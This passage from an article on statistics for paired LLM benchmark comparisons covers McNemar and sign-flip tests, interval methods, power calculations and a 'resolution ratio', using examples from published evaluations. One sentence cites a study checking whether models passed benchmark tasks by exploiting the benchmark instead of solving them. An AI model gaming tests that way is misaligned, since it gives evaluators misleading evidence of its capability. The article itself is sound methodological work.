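The same disagreement can occur on a benchmark 250 times larger. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared two small open models, gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Gemma scored 82.5% and Llama 82.0%, a gap of 0.46 points on 10,042 items. Only one of the models was right on 544 items, gemma on 295 and Llama on 249.

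The chi-squared and mid-p versions both give a p-value of 0.049, and the exact test gives 0.054. Kotawala's paired bootstrap interval also contained zero, but it must have only just done so, because the ±1.96 formula gives gemma a lead of 46 items with a margin of 45.7. The p-values are much closer together than for A and B because, with 544 discordant items, any single split has little probability. They still fall on either side of the threshold, so a leaderboard that starred significant gaps would star this one or not depending on the formula, although 0.049 and 0.054 are practically the same strength of evidence. Kotawala made 40 comparisons between five open models of similar size on four benchmarks, including this one on HellaSwag. Seven of the 40 gaps were two points or less. This was the only one of those seven on which the methods disagreed, and no method found a significant difference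 in the other six.

A smaller gap can also be more convincing than a larger one if it comes from fewer discordant items. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam-style questions, Kotawala tested neighbouring models in a leaderboard's top ten. The first and second, two versions of the same model family, were 1.2 points apart and disagreed on only 364 questions, which split 253 to 111. The exact p-value is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴. The fifth and sixth were 1.9 points apart and disagreed on 3,134 questions, which split 1,680 to 1,454. The p-value is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, which is weaker evidence but still clearly significant.

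### Graded scores and the sign-flip test

Some benchmarks give partial credit, for instance for the share of tests that a patch passes. McNemar's test doesn't apply to such scores, but the coin-tossing idea still works, as a sign-flip permutation test. If the two models are interchangeable, swapping their scores on any defect would have been just as likely a result. A swap reverses the sign of the difference d between the two scores on that defect. The researcher therefore tosses a coin for each defect, reverses the sign of d on heads, and recomputes the average difference:

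T = (±d₁ ± d₂ ± … ± dₙ) / n

The p-value is the share of all sign patterns in which T is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

Suppose two models attempt five defects, and the first model's lead in the share of tests passed is 50, 40, 30, 20 and −10 percentage points, an average of 26. A sign-flip test considers all 2⁵ = 32 ways of assigning plus or minus signs to these five differences. Four of them give an average of at least 26 in either direction: the observed pattern, the all-positive pattern and their mirror images. The p-value is therefore 4/32, or 0.125. An exact McNemar test that recorded only which model did better on each defect would have a 4–1 split and a p-value of 0.375. The sign-flip test gives a smaller p-value because it also uses the size of each difference, and the first model's one loss was small.

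Chandrahas's library checks every pattern for up to 12 items. Forty defects have about a trillion patterns, so for larger sets, programs draw perhaps 10,000 at random. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out that no finite number of draws can justify a p-value of zero, even if none of them reaches the observed average. The usual remedy is to count the observed result as one of the draws. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead sets a minimum p-value of 0.0001.

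With pass/fail results, d is 1 when only A fixes the defect, −1 when only B does, and 0 for a tie. Reversing the sign of a zero changes nothing, so the 26 ties drop out. The remaining 14 defects have 16,384 equally likely sign patterns, of which 940 are at least as lopsided as 11–3. The p-value is again 0.057, because the sign-flip test and the exact McNemar test are identical for pass/fail results.

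For graded scores, the test assumes that the two models are interchangeable, which is a stronger assumption than equal averages. If one model usually does slightly better than the other but occasionally does much worse, their averages can match even though the models are not interchangeable. The test's error rate is then only approximately right.

Sun, Liu and colleagues use both tests in *Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (2026). They asked a model to write 275 data-analysis programs, with and without material retrieved from the code and examples of the physics software it had to use. Another model graded each program from 0 to 100. In one scaffold, the retrieved material raised the average grade by 3.8 points, with a sign-flip p-value of 0.013. In the other, it raised the average by 11.6 points, with a p-value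 of 0.00002, about the smallest possible with their 50,000 random patterns. They used the exact McNemar test for the pass/fail outcomes.

### What an unambiguous difference looks like

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 849 tasks that require a formal proof that a piece of systems software meets its specification, with a program to check each proof. OpenAI's o4-mini completed 17% of the tasks, and its later model GPT-5 completed 50%. Of the 327 tasks that only one of the two models completed, o4-mini completed 23 and GPT-5 completed 304. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to complete about 163 of these, with a standard deviation of 9. GPT-5's count is more than 15 standard deviations above that. The exact p-value is 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁴, and every version of the test would lead to the same conclusion.

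The p-value still does not show that the model alone made the difference, because o4-mini ran in one company's coding scaffold and GPT-5 in another's. Yang and colleagues also ran both models in their own scaffold, where o4-mini succeeded on 41% of tasks and GPT-5 on 56%. They don't list the discordant tasks for that pair, but the success rates are enough to put an upper limit on the p-value. It would be below 0.0001 even if the two models had never succeeded on the same task, which is the least favourable case for GPT-5.

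A comparison can give a clear result without hundreds of tasks. Sun and colleagues compared two ways of repairing 113 programs that had failed on the first attempt. Giving the model targeted information about the software alongside the error messages repaired 26 programs that the error messages alone did not, while the error messages alone repaired 5 that the combination did not (exact p = 0.0002). *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) includes an example with 40 flawed mechanics problems, as many items as in the comparison of A and B, and reports how often a model rejected them under different conditions. The discordant problems split 20 to 0 between one pair of conditions (exact p = 0.000002) and 6 to 5 between another pair on the same 40 problems (p = 1).

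## Can the interval be trusted when there are only tens of defects?

The bootstrap and the ±1.96 formula gave almost the same interval for A's lead over B. Both methods use the observed results to estimate how much the results could vary. In a set of tens of defects, an outcome that is fairly common in the wider population may never occur, and both methods then give it a probability of zero. The resulting interval can be far too narrow.

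### Zero repairs and a 4–0 split

Suppose a model fixes none of 40 defects. Every bootstrap resample then consists of 40 failures, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The ±1.96 formula gives the same interval because p(1 − p) is zero. This interval implies that the model can never repair a defect, but a model with a true repair rate of 5% would fail on all 40 about 13% of the time. A model that fixes all 40 has the same problem, with an interval from 100% to 100%.

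Zero counts come up in practice. In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for passes that models had obtained by exploiting a benchmark instead of solving the task. They confirmed none in one group of 48 tasks that GPT-5.5 had passed. The usual formula would have put the true rate at exactly zero, so they used the Wilson interval, which runs from 0% to 7.4%. In another group, a count of zero among 295 tasks gave an upper limit of 1.3%.

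The same problem affects comparisons. Suppose A fixes four defects that B misses, B fixes none that A misses, and the models tie on the other 36. A leads by 10 percentage points. A resample shows no lead only if it happens to leave out all four discordant defects, which has a probability of

(36/40)⁴⁰ = 0.9⁴⁰ = 1.5%

This is less than 2.5%, so the lower end of the bootstrap interval is above zero. The full interval runs from 2.5 to 20 points, and a researcher relying on it would conclude that A is the better model. But the models differ on only four defects, all in A's favor. Four fair coin tosses would all land the same way with probability 0.125, which is the exact McNemar p-value.

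The bootstrap goes wrong here because it draws from a population with no defects that only B can fix. The data don't justify that assumption, since finding none in 40 is compatible with a true share of up to about 8.8%, nearly as large as the 10% observed for A.

A larger benchmark doesn't solve this. For a 4–0 split among N defects, the share of resamples with no discordant defect is (1 − 4/N)ᴺ, which is below 1.9% for every N. With 500 defects, the bootstrap interval for a 4–0 split is 0.2 to 1.6 points, which still excludes zero, while the exact p-value remains 0.125.

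### Intervals for one repair rate

The ±1.96 formula calculates the standard error at the observed rate. The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, calculates it at each possible value of the true rate instead. For an observed rate r, it contains every true rate p that satisfies

|r − p| ≤ 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

Solving this for p, and writing z for 1.96, gives

Wilson interval = [ r + z²/(2n) ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

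With no repairs, r is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 40 defects that is 3.84/43.84, or 8.8%. For model A, which fixed 26 of 40, the interval runs from 49.5% to 77.9%. Its centre is 63.7%, slightly closer to 50% than the observed 65%. This interval includes 50%, which agrees with the exact two-sided test, whereas the ±1.96 interval just excluded 50%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, avoids the normal approximation altogether. It contains every true rate under which the observed number of repairs would not be in the most extreme 2.5% on either side. For s repairs among n defects, its ends are percentiles of the beta distribution, a family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

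lower end = 2.5th percentile of Beta(s, n − s + 1)

upper end = 97.5th percentile of Beta(s + 1, n − s)

If s is zero, the lower end is zero and the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is again 8.8% for 40 defects. For model A, the interval is 48.3% to 79.4%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often, for the same reason that the exact McNemar test is strict.

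A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the researcher believes about the true rate before seeing any results. A uniform prior makes every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely. After s repairs among n defects, the updated distribution is

true repair rate ~ Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1)

and its 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the interval. Model A's distribution is Beta(27, 15) and its interval is 49.4% to 77.9%, almost identical to Wilson's. Statisticians call this a credible interval. If the prior is right, the true rate really does have a 95% probability of being inside it, which is the meaning that many people mistakenly give to a confidence interval.

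| Defects fixed | Percentile bootstrap | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% | 0% to 8.8% | 0.1% to 8.6% |
| 26 of 40 | 50% to 80% | 49.5% to 77.9% | 48.3% to 79.4% | 49.4% to 77.9% |
| 38 of 40 | 87.5% to 100% | 83.5% to 98.6% | 83.1% to 99.4% | 83.5% to 98.5% |

The choice of interval method matters a great deal when a model scores near 0% or 100%, and strong models often score near 100% on an ageing benchmark. It hardly matters for scores in the middle of the range, even with only 40 defects.

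### An interval for the gap

Douglas Bonett and Robert Price proposed a simple interval for paired results in 2012. It adds two imaginary defects to the benchmark, one that only A fixes and one that only B fixes, and then applies the ordinary paired formula. With b defects that only A fixes, c that only B fixes and N in total, the adjusted shares are

b′ = (b + 1) / (N + 2) and c′ = (c + 1) / (N + 2)

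and the interval is

b′ − c′ ± 1.96 × √( ( b′ + c′ − (b′ − c′)² ) / (N + 2) )

The added defects keep both shares above zero. For A and B, the shares are 12/42 and 4/42, and the interval is 19.0 ± 17.8 points, or 1.3 to 36.8.

| Split on 40 defects | Bootstrap interval (points) | Bonett–Price interval (points) | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 0 to 0 | −6.6 to 6.6 | 1 |
| 4–0 | 2.5 to 20 | −1.5 to 20.6 | 0.125 |
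| 11–3 | 2.5 to 37.5 | 1.3 to 36.8 | 0.057 |

The bootstrap performs worst on the 0–0 split, where the models succeed and fail on the same defects, because it gives a gap of exactly zero with no uncertainty. The two intervals are similar for the 11–3 split because it has enough discordant defects on both sides.

For the 11–3 split, the Bonett–Price interval excludes zero, although the exact test is not significant at the 0.05 level. The interval is approximate, and here it agrees with the mid-p version of McNemar's test, which gave p = 0.035. A paper that reports both an interval and a p-value should use methods that usually agree, which is why Arawjo recommends mid-p. The main alternative, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, was slightly more powerful but contradicted the Bonett–Price interval about three times as often as mid-p did.

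### Simulations with 3 to 100 items

A researcher can check an interval's coverage in a simulation by setting the true repair rate, generating many small benchmarks and counting how often the interval contains that rate. This check isn't possible on a real benchmark because the true rate is unknown.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) did this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem) to argue against the ±1.96 formula on small benchmarks. They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), or 80,000 sets in total. They computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and repeated the experiment five times.

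With 100 items, the nominal 95% interval from the formula contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The set-up is simple enough to work out the expected coverage at the smaller sizes exactly:

| Items | Coverage of the ±1.96 interval |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 77% |
| 30 | 87% |
| 100 | 92.5% |

With 30 items, about half of the misses come from sets in which the model got everything right or everything wrong, which gives an interval of zero width. The bootstrap did about as badly as the formula, even with 10,000 resamples. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their intended coverage at every size, while Clopper–Pearson was wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson or the Bayesian interval for a single model.

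This experiment favors the Bayesian interval because the simulated true rates came from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior that the interval assumes. When the two match, the average coverage is mathematically guaranteed to be 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also ran several more informative tests in which the two differ, including some with true rates concentrated around 83% or 17%. The Bayesian intervals then tended to be too wide in small sets, a problem that faded as the sets grew. Their coverage generally stayed at least as good as the formula's, so a uniform prior is fairly safe for a single repair rate.

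For two models on the same items, Bowyer and colleagues developed a paired Bayesian interval. Their program draws 10,000 possible combinations of A's true rate, B's true rate and a correlation between the models, using a prior that favours positive correlations. Each combination implies a probability for the four possible outcomes on a defect. The program then weights the combination by how well it explains the observed counts. For A and B, the weight is

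P(both fix)¹⁵ × P(only A fixes)¹¹ × P(only B fixes)³ × P(neither fixes)¹¹

Finally, the program resamples the combinations in proportion to their weights and takes the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the gap. In the simulations, this interval had good coverage at all four sizes, while the bootstrap and the paired ±1.96 formula had coverage well below 95% in the small sets. The paired Bayesian method is therefore better than these two usual choices, but it may not be the best available, because Bowyer and colleagues didn't test the Bonett–Price interval.

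They also consider a simpler version acceptable, which draws A's and B's rates from separate beta distributions and ignores the pairing. For A and B, this gives an interval of about −2 to 39 points, wider than the paired intervals.

Another common textbook remedy for small samples is to replace 1.96 with a larger number from the t-distribution. In a comparison of two independent models, Bowyer and colleagues found that this improved coverage, but in the smallest sets it gave intervals more than 100 percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful.

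### What a Bayesian probability depends on

Bayesian methods can also give the probability that A is the better model, which most leaderboard readers want to know and neither a p-value nor a bootstrap can provide. With the separate beta distributions, this probability is about 96%. A simple paired calculation starts with a uniform prior on A's share of the discordant defects. An 11–3 split updates the prior to Beta(12, 4), which gives a 98% probability that A's true share is above half.

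These probabilities depend heavily on the prior when the sample is small. With a uniform prior, a 4–0 split gives a 97% probability that A is better. But that prior assumes that a model is as likely to win nearly all the discordant defects as about half of them. For two models next to each other on a leaderboard, a prior concentrated around one half may be more realistic. With a Beta(10, 10) prior, which carries about as much weight as 20 earlier discordant defects that split evenly, the same 4–0 split gives 80%.

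Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad priors so that the interval depends on the benchmark results rather than on anyone's opinion of the models. This is sensible for a published comparison. But a claim that A is "97% likely to be better" after four discordant defects still depends heavily on the prior, and a paper that makes such a claim should state the prior next to it.

### Simulations with 15 to 100 items

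Arawjo tested a longer list of methods in September 2026, on benchmarks of 15, 30, 50, 80 and 100 items. The single-model simulations used 12 true pass rates from 2% to 98%, seven of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. The paired simulations varied the pass rates, the size of the gap and the similarity of the two models' results. They also included lopsided cases, such as one in which the second model passes 38.4% of the items that the first fails, while the reverse happens on only 0.1%. Each paired setting had 300 simulated benchmarks.

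For single models, the results support Bowyer and colleagues. The percentile bootstrap's average coverage was 69.4% with 15 items and 91.4% with 100. Wilson's average coverage stayed between 94.6% and 96.0% at all five sizes, though it fell to 90.8% in the worst individual setting. Clopper–Pearson's coverage never fell below 95%, but its intervals were about 10% wider than Wilson's on average.

On paired pass/fail results, the bootstrap did even worse. The figures below are the average coverage of nominal 95% intervals in the artificial data.

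| Method | 15 items | 30 | 50 | 80 | 100 | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 62.9% | 76.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% | 88.6% | 1.0% |
| BCa bootstrap | 55.1% | 70.3% | 77.9% | 83.6% | 85.6% | 1.0% |
| Smooth bootstrap | 68.4% | 81.1% | 86.9% | 90.4% | 91.5% | 3.0% |
| Paired Bayesian | 98.6% | 98.0% | 97.3% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 89.0% |
| Bonett–Price | 99.2% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 91.7% |

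No version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage, even with 100 items. The smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to the resampled scores, came closest. The BCa and studentized versions are more accurate than the percentile interval in large samples, but they were less accurate here. The studentized version covered the true gap 59.1% of the time with 15 items and 87.9% with 100. Both versions estimate their corrections from the same few discordant items, so the corrections are unreliable in small samples, where they are most needed. Switching to BCa because a benchmark is small therefore probably makes the interval less trustworthy.

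The averages depend on which cases went into the simulation, and Arawjo chose many difficult ones. A second set of simulations drew small samples from real models' benchmark results and treated the score on the whole benchmark as the truth. In these simulations, the percentile bootstrap covered the true gap 83.0% of the time with 15 items, 91.0% with 30, 93.5% with 50 and 95.5% with 100. The finding that no bootstrap reaches 95% at 100 items therefore applies only to the artificial data. On the real data, coverage is still clearly below 95% with 15 or 30 items, but only slightly below it with 50.

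Arawjo advises strongly against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. This is good advice for paired pass/fail results, because the Bonett–Price interval is more reliable and easy to calculate from two counts. But a published bootstrap interval on 80 defects isn't necessarily badly wrong. Readers can check the discordant counts. If neither is close to zero, the bootstrap interval will usually be close to the Bonett–Price one.

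### Low coverage with few false positives

In Arawjo's simulations, the percentile bootstrap rarely found a difference between equally good models, despite its poor coverage. When the true gap was zero, it found a significant difference 1.9% of the time with 20 artificial items and 4.0% with 100. In the samples from real benchmarks, the rates were 3.7% and 4.9%.

When two models disagree on three or fewer of 40 defects, the bootstrap interval always includes zero, so it can't produce a false positive. With four disagreements, it excludes zero whenever all four favour the same model, which happens 12.5% of the time between equally good models. This rate falls to 6.3% with five disagreements and 3.1% with six. A benchmark on which two models seldom disagree will therefore have few false positives overall, although the interval overstates the evidence from a 4–0 split.

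Coverage suffers most when there is a small real gap. Suppose model A fixes every defect that model B fixes, plus another 2% of all defects, so the true gap is two points. A set of 40 defects has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of containing none that only A can fix. The bootstrap interval is then 0 to 0, which misses the true gap. This is an error even though nobody has falsely declared a winner, because a reader would conclude that the models are equally good when the data can't rule out a gap of several points in either direction.

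### Where the two studies disagree

Both studies reject the bootstrap for small sets and accept the Wilson interval for a single model. For comparisons between models, Bowyer and colleagues recommend their paired Bayesian interval, whereas Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval.

The difference in average coverage is too small to settle the matter. Arawjo objects mainly to the Bayesian method's worst cases and false positives. In tests of equally good models, its false positive rate rose from 2.1% with 20 artificial items to 9.4% with 100, and it reached 30.7% in one setting based on real data. Arawjo also found that the method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. More data should normally improve a statistical method, so the likely cause is the way the program computes the interval rather than the Bayesian model itself. The 10,000 combinations come from the prior. As the benchmark grows,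 fewer of them fit the data, until the interval depends on only a handful. The problem would be worst for two models with very similar results, where only a narrow range of combinations fits. Drawing more combinations, or choosing them better, should help.

Bonett–Price has a drawback too, because it is conservative in very small sets, with 99.2% coverage at 15 items, and so misses more real differences. In Arawjo's artificial comparisons with a real gap, it detected the gap 20.4% of the time, against 24.4% for the paired Bayesian interval and 25.6% for the percentile bootstrap. A modified May–Johnson interval had the best balance of width and coverage, but Arawjo rejected it because its coverage fell to 80% in the worst setting. It would still be a reasonable choice for someone who cares more about typical performance than about the worst case.

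For most users, Bonett–Price is the better default. It requires no prior or random draws, its formula fits on one line, and its coverage was at least 90% in every setting Arawjo tested.

### Why the bootstrap works on 500 items

Kotawala's simulation seems to contradict all this. It generated pairs of equally good models on 500 items, with accuracies of 50%, 70% or 90% and varying similarity between the models. It simulated 1,500 benchmarks for each of five combinations of accuracy and similarity. Declaring a difference whenever the percentile bootstrap interval excluded zero gave a false-positive rate within 0.9 percentage points of the intended 5% in every combination. McNemar's chi-squared test was equally accurate. When Kotawala introduced a gap that the tests should have detected 80% of the time, the bootstrap typically detected it 79% of the time and the exact test 76%.

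These results are compatible with Arawjo's, partly because the two studies measured different things. Kotawala's 500-item study counted false positives between equally good models, which the bootstrap also kept low in Arawjo's small sets. Kotawala did not measure how often the interval contains the true gap when that gap isn't zero, and this is where the intervals failed in Arawjo's small sets.

A larger benchmark also tends to have many more discordant items. If two models each have 90% accuracy and their successes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 90 of 500 items. A sample with that many will almost certainly include both kinds of discordant item, and the resamples can approximate the population well. In the earlier example, 2% of all defects are ones that A fixes and B can't. The chance that a benchmark contains none of these falls from 45% with 40 defects to 0.004% with 500.

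Kotawala's study had no models with 2% or 98% accuracy and no extremely lopsided pairs, so it doesn't show that the bootstrap is reliable on every benchmark of 500 items. Two versions of the same model might differ on only four of the 500 items, and if one version got all four right, the difference would still be significant under the bootstrap. Bowyer and colleagues also decline to name a number of items above which the usual formula is always reliable.

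### A benchmark with 50 tasks

Small sets are attractive because coding agents are expensive to run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. One of its two software-engineering benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified Mini, which has 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

A model that completes 25 of the 50 tasks has a Wilson interval from 37% to 63%. The Bonett–Price interval for the difference between two models excludes zero only if one leads by at least six tasks, or 12 percentage points. A six-task lead is enough only if the trailing model completes at most one task that the leader fails; if it completes more, the lead must be larger. A power calculation can estimate how many tasks a benchmark needs to detect a smaller gap.

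Kapoor and colleagues report that a scaffold designed for this kind of task beat a general-purpose one in 11 of 12 runs on SWE-bench Verified Mini. If these were 12 independent comparisons, the exact p-value for an 11–1 split would be 0.006. They aren't independent, because they all use the same 50 tasks. If those tasks happen to suit the specialised scaffold, they may suit it with every model. The result is good evidence that the scaffold's advantage doesn't depend on one particular model, but testing more models would not reduce the uncertainty that comes from using only 50 tasks.

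## How many defects are needed to detect a given gap?

Before running any model on a benchmark, researchers can estimate how small a gap it will detect. The estimate depends on power, the probability that a test detects a gap of a given true size. By convention, power of at least 80% is considered adequate, and the smallest true gap that meets this standard is the benchmark's minimum detectable gap.

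### Deriving the number

A test at the 0.05 level declares a difference when the observed gap is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed gap would fall short of the threshold about half the time, and the power would be only 50%. To raise it to 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre:

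minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error

For N defects, the standard error is √(variance / N), where the variance is that of the paired difference on a single defect. With pass/fail results this difference is 1, −1 or 0, so its average square is the share of discordant defects. Its average is the gap, and therefore

variance = share of discordant defects − gap²

Substituting the standard error and solving for N gives

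N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / gap²

For A and B, 35% of the defects are discordant and the gap is 0.20, so the variance is 0.35 − 0.04 = 0.31. Detecting a true gap of 20 points takes 7.85 × 0.31 / 0.04, or about 61 defects. With 40 defects and the same variance, the smallest detectable gap is about 25 points, which is more than A's 20-point lead.

| True gap | 10% of defects discordant | 20% discordant | 35% discordant |
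|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | impossible | 32 | 61 |
| 10 points | 71 | 150 | 270 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 | 1,090 |
| 2 points | 1,950 | 3,920 | 6,860 |

At 35% discordance, a five-point gap takes more than twice as many defects as SWE-bench Verified has.

These figures are slightly optimistic for small benchmarks, because the formula relies on the normal approximation. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation instead. The researcher assumes a share of defects for each outcome, generates thousands of benchmarks with those shares, runs the planned test on each and counts how often it detects the difference. For 40 defects with the shares observed for A and B, the exact McNemar test has a power of 49%, while the formula gives 62%. The exact test needs about 73 defects, rather than 61, to reach 80% power.

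### Estimating the variance in advance

The researcher has to choose the gap and estimate the discordance before seeing the results. The gap should be the smallest one that would matter in practice. Card and colleagues suggest estimating the discordance from the two models' results on a separate validation set. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the share of questions on which two models agreed was almost the same in the validation and test sets, with a correlation of 0.99 across pairs of models. In code repair, the estimate could come from earlier models' published results for each defect.

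A researcher who doesn't know how much the models' successes overlap can cautiously assume that they are independent. Models with repair rates of 65% and 45% would then disagree on 51.5% of defects, and detecting the 20-point gap would take 94 defects instead of 61. An unpaired comparison would also need 94 defects for each model.

Pairing often reduces the number of items needed by more than this. In the 40 comparisons between small open models, Kotawala found that an unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many items as the paired one. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but the sample-size formula Miller derives is paired.

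In a worked example, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point gap takes 969 questions, and concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation assumes a variance of 1/9, which for pass/fail results means that the models disagree on only about 11% of questions. If they disagree on 35%, detecting the same gap takes about 3,000 questions, so 1,000 is a low target for many code-repair comparisons.

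Running each model several times also lowers the minimum detectable gap. Miller's formula divides the run-to-run part of the variance by the number of runs and leaves the item-sampling part unchanged. In an example with 198 questions and a lot of run-to-run noise, going from one run to ten lowers the minimum detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5, and even an unlimited number of runs would not bring it below 6.6. With the same variances, 40 defects would detect a gap of about 30 points with one run and 17 with ten. This is a substantial improvement when new defects are hard to collect, though it would be smaller for models that behave more consistently.

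### A twofold error with unpaired calculators

Many power calculators handle only unpaired data. If the calculator gives the size needed for each of two independent groups, a researcher can adapt the answer to paired data by multiplying it by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two models' results. In Kotawala's example, with success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the size per group is about 1,470, and multiplying it by 0.70 gives roughly the correct paired size of 1,028.

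A formula that includes the variance of only one group gives 736, which the multiplication reduces to 515. A benchmark of that size would have about 50% power instead of the intended 80%. Kotawala reports that Jacob Cohen's textbook formula, G*Power and the R package pwr all return 736. This appears to be wrong for pwr at least, because its function for two equal groups includes both variances and gives about 1,470. The mistake is easy to make by hand, although Kotawala does not claim that it occurs in published evaluations. Computing the variance from the discordant share, as above, avoids it.

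### Why significant gaps are often exaggerated

Low power makes a researcher likely to miss a real difference. It also makes the differences that reach significance misleading, because when the true gap is small compared with the standard error, the observed gap can pass the threshold only if chance has enlarged it.

Card and colleagues illustrate this with a test set of 500 items, a true gap of two points and models that agree on 90% of items. The observed gap has to reach about three points to be significant, which happens about a quarter of the time. These significant gaps average 1.9 times the true gap. With 2,000 items, the observed gap is significant nearly 80% of the time, and the significant gaps average 1.1 times the true gap.

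The effect is stronger with 40 defects. Suppose A's true lead is 10 points and the models disagree on 35% of defects. By the normal approximation, A's observed lead is significant only if it reaches about 18 points, which happens 19% of the time. The average significant lead is 23 points, more than twice the true one. If the true lead is two points, significant results are rarer, and about a quarter of them favour the weaker model. Andrew Gelman and John Carlin called exaggerating the lead a type M (magnitude) error and favouring the wrong model a type S (sign) error.

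Card and colleagues applied this reasoning to GLUE, then a leading collection of language-understanding tasks. On its three smallest test sets, the average claimed improvement was well below the minimum detectable gap. On the smallest, with 147 items, the minimum detectable gap was about 5.3 points and the average claimed improvement was 1.7. They estimated that 46% of the published comparisons they collected had adequate power. Code-repair benchmarks with tens of defects are smaller than any of these test sets.

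### The resolution ratio

Kotawala turns the sample-size formula into a statistic for leaderboards. Let N* be the number of items needed to detect, with 80% power, a true gap as large as the observed one. The resolution ratio is

q = N / N*

and Kotawala calls a gap resolved if q is at least 1. For A and B, q is 40/61, or 0.66.

This standard is stricter than significance at the 0.05 level. A resolved gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors from zero (a p-value of about 0.005 or less), while a gap with a p-value of exactly 0.05 has a q of about one half. The gap between gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag is close to the 0.05 threshold, and it is significant under some tests but not others. Its N* is 20,255, about twice the number of items in the benchmark.

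On an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, 11 of Kotawala's 40 comparisons were unresolved. These were all seven gaps of up to two points and four of the ten between two and five points. Every gap above five points was resolved. Among the ten leading models on MMLU-Pro, four of the nine gaps between neighbours were unresolved despite the benchmark's 12,032 questions. Three of these gaps were less than a quarter of a point. The fourth was 0.86 points, and its exact p-value of 0.008 is fairly strong evidence of a real difference even though the comparison was unresolved.

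To check the formula, Kotawala took three pairs of models with gaps of 6 to 10 points and repeatedly drew N* items from the real results. McNemar's test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of the draws. With 20% fewer items, the detection rate fell to about 70%.

### Power calculated from the observed gap

N* uses the observed gap, so it might seem open to a well-known criticism of "observed power", the power a test would have had if the true gap equalled the observed one. Researchers sometimes calculate this after a non-significant result. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, found articles recommending such calculations in 19 scientific journals. They showed that observed power adds no information because, for a given test, it depends only on the p-value. A result at exactly p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, and higher p-values give lower observed power.

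Using observed power as evidence also leads to a contradiction. Two non-significant comparisons with p-values of 0.06 and 0.60 have observed power of about 47% and 8%. The first is stronger evidence that the models differ, because its p-value is lower. Yet advocates of the method would say it is also better evidence that the models are equal, because it had a higher chance of finding a difference and found none. Hoenig and Heisey show that the same contradiction arises when a researcher computes the minimum detectable gap after a non-significant result and treats it as an upper limit on the true gap. In one of their examples, the power to detect a true value of 4 was 97%, so this reasoning would rule out 4, although the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01 and includes it.

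Kotawala responds that the resolution ratio describes how large a benchmark should be and is not an argument that two models are equal. Kotawala also acknowledges that, for a single comparison, q contains no more information than the p-value from the same normal approximation. This interpretation avoids the contradiction, but all the uncertainty in the observed gap still carries over to N*. If A's true lead is 10 points, the comparison needs about 270 defects, not 61. Significant gaps tend to be exaggerated, so an N* calculated from one will often be too small. Kotawala therefore recommends reporting a bootstrap interval for N*. For designing a benchmark, it is better to calculate N* from a gap chosen for its practical importance than from an observed gap.

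That calculation is legitimate even after the results are in, because it does not use the observed gap. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) makes a similar point and rejects the view that power calculations are always sound before an experiment and always suspect afterwards.

### Showing that two models are nearly equal

Hoenig and Heisey recommend confidence intervals for interpreting a non-significant result. Two of Kotawala's model pairs show why the p-value is not enough. On Winogrande, a test of common-sense reasoning with 1,267 items, one model alone was right on 121 items and the other alone on 120. For another pair on MMLU-Pro, the counts were 1,449 and 1,439. Both gaps are 0.08 points, and the exact p-values are 1.00 and 0.87. The 90% interval for the gap is about −1.9 to 2.1 points on Winogrande. On MMLU-Pro it is −0.7 to 0.8, if the questions are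 independent. The MMLU-Pro results are therefore much stronger evidence that the two models are close, even though their p-value is lower.

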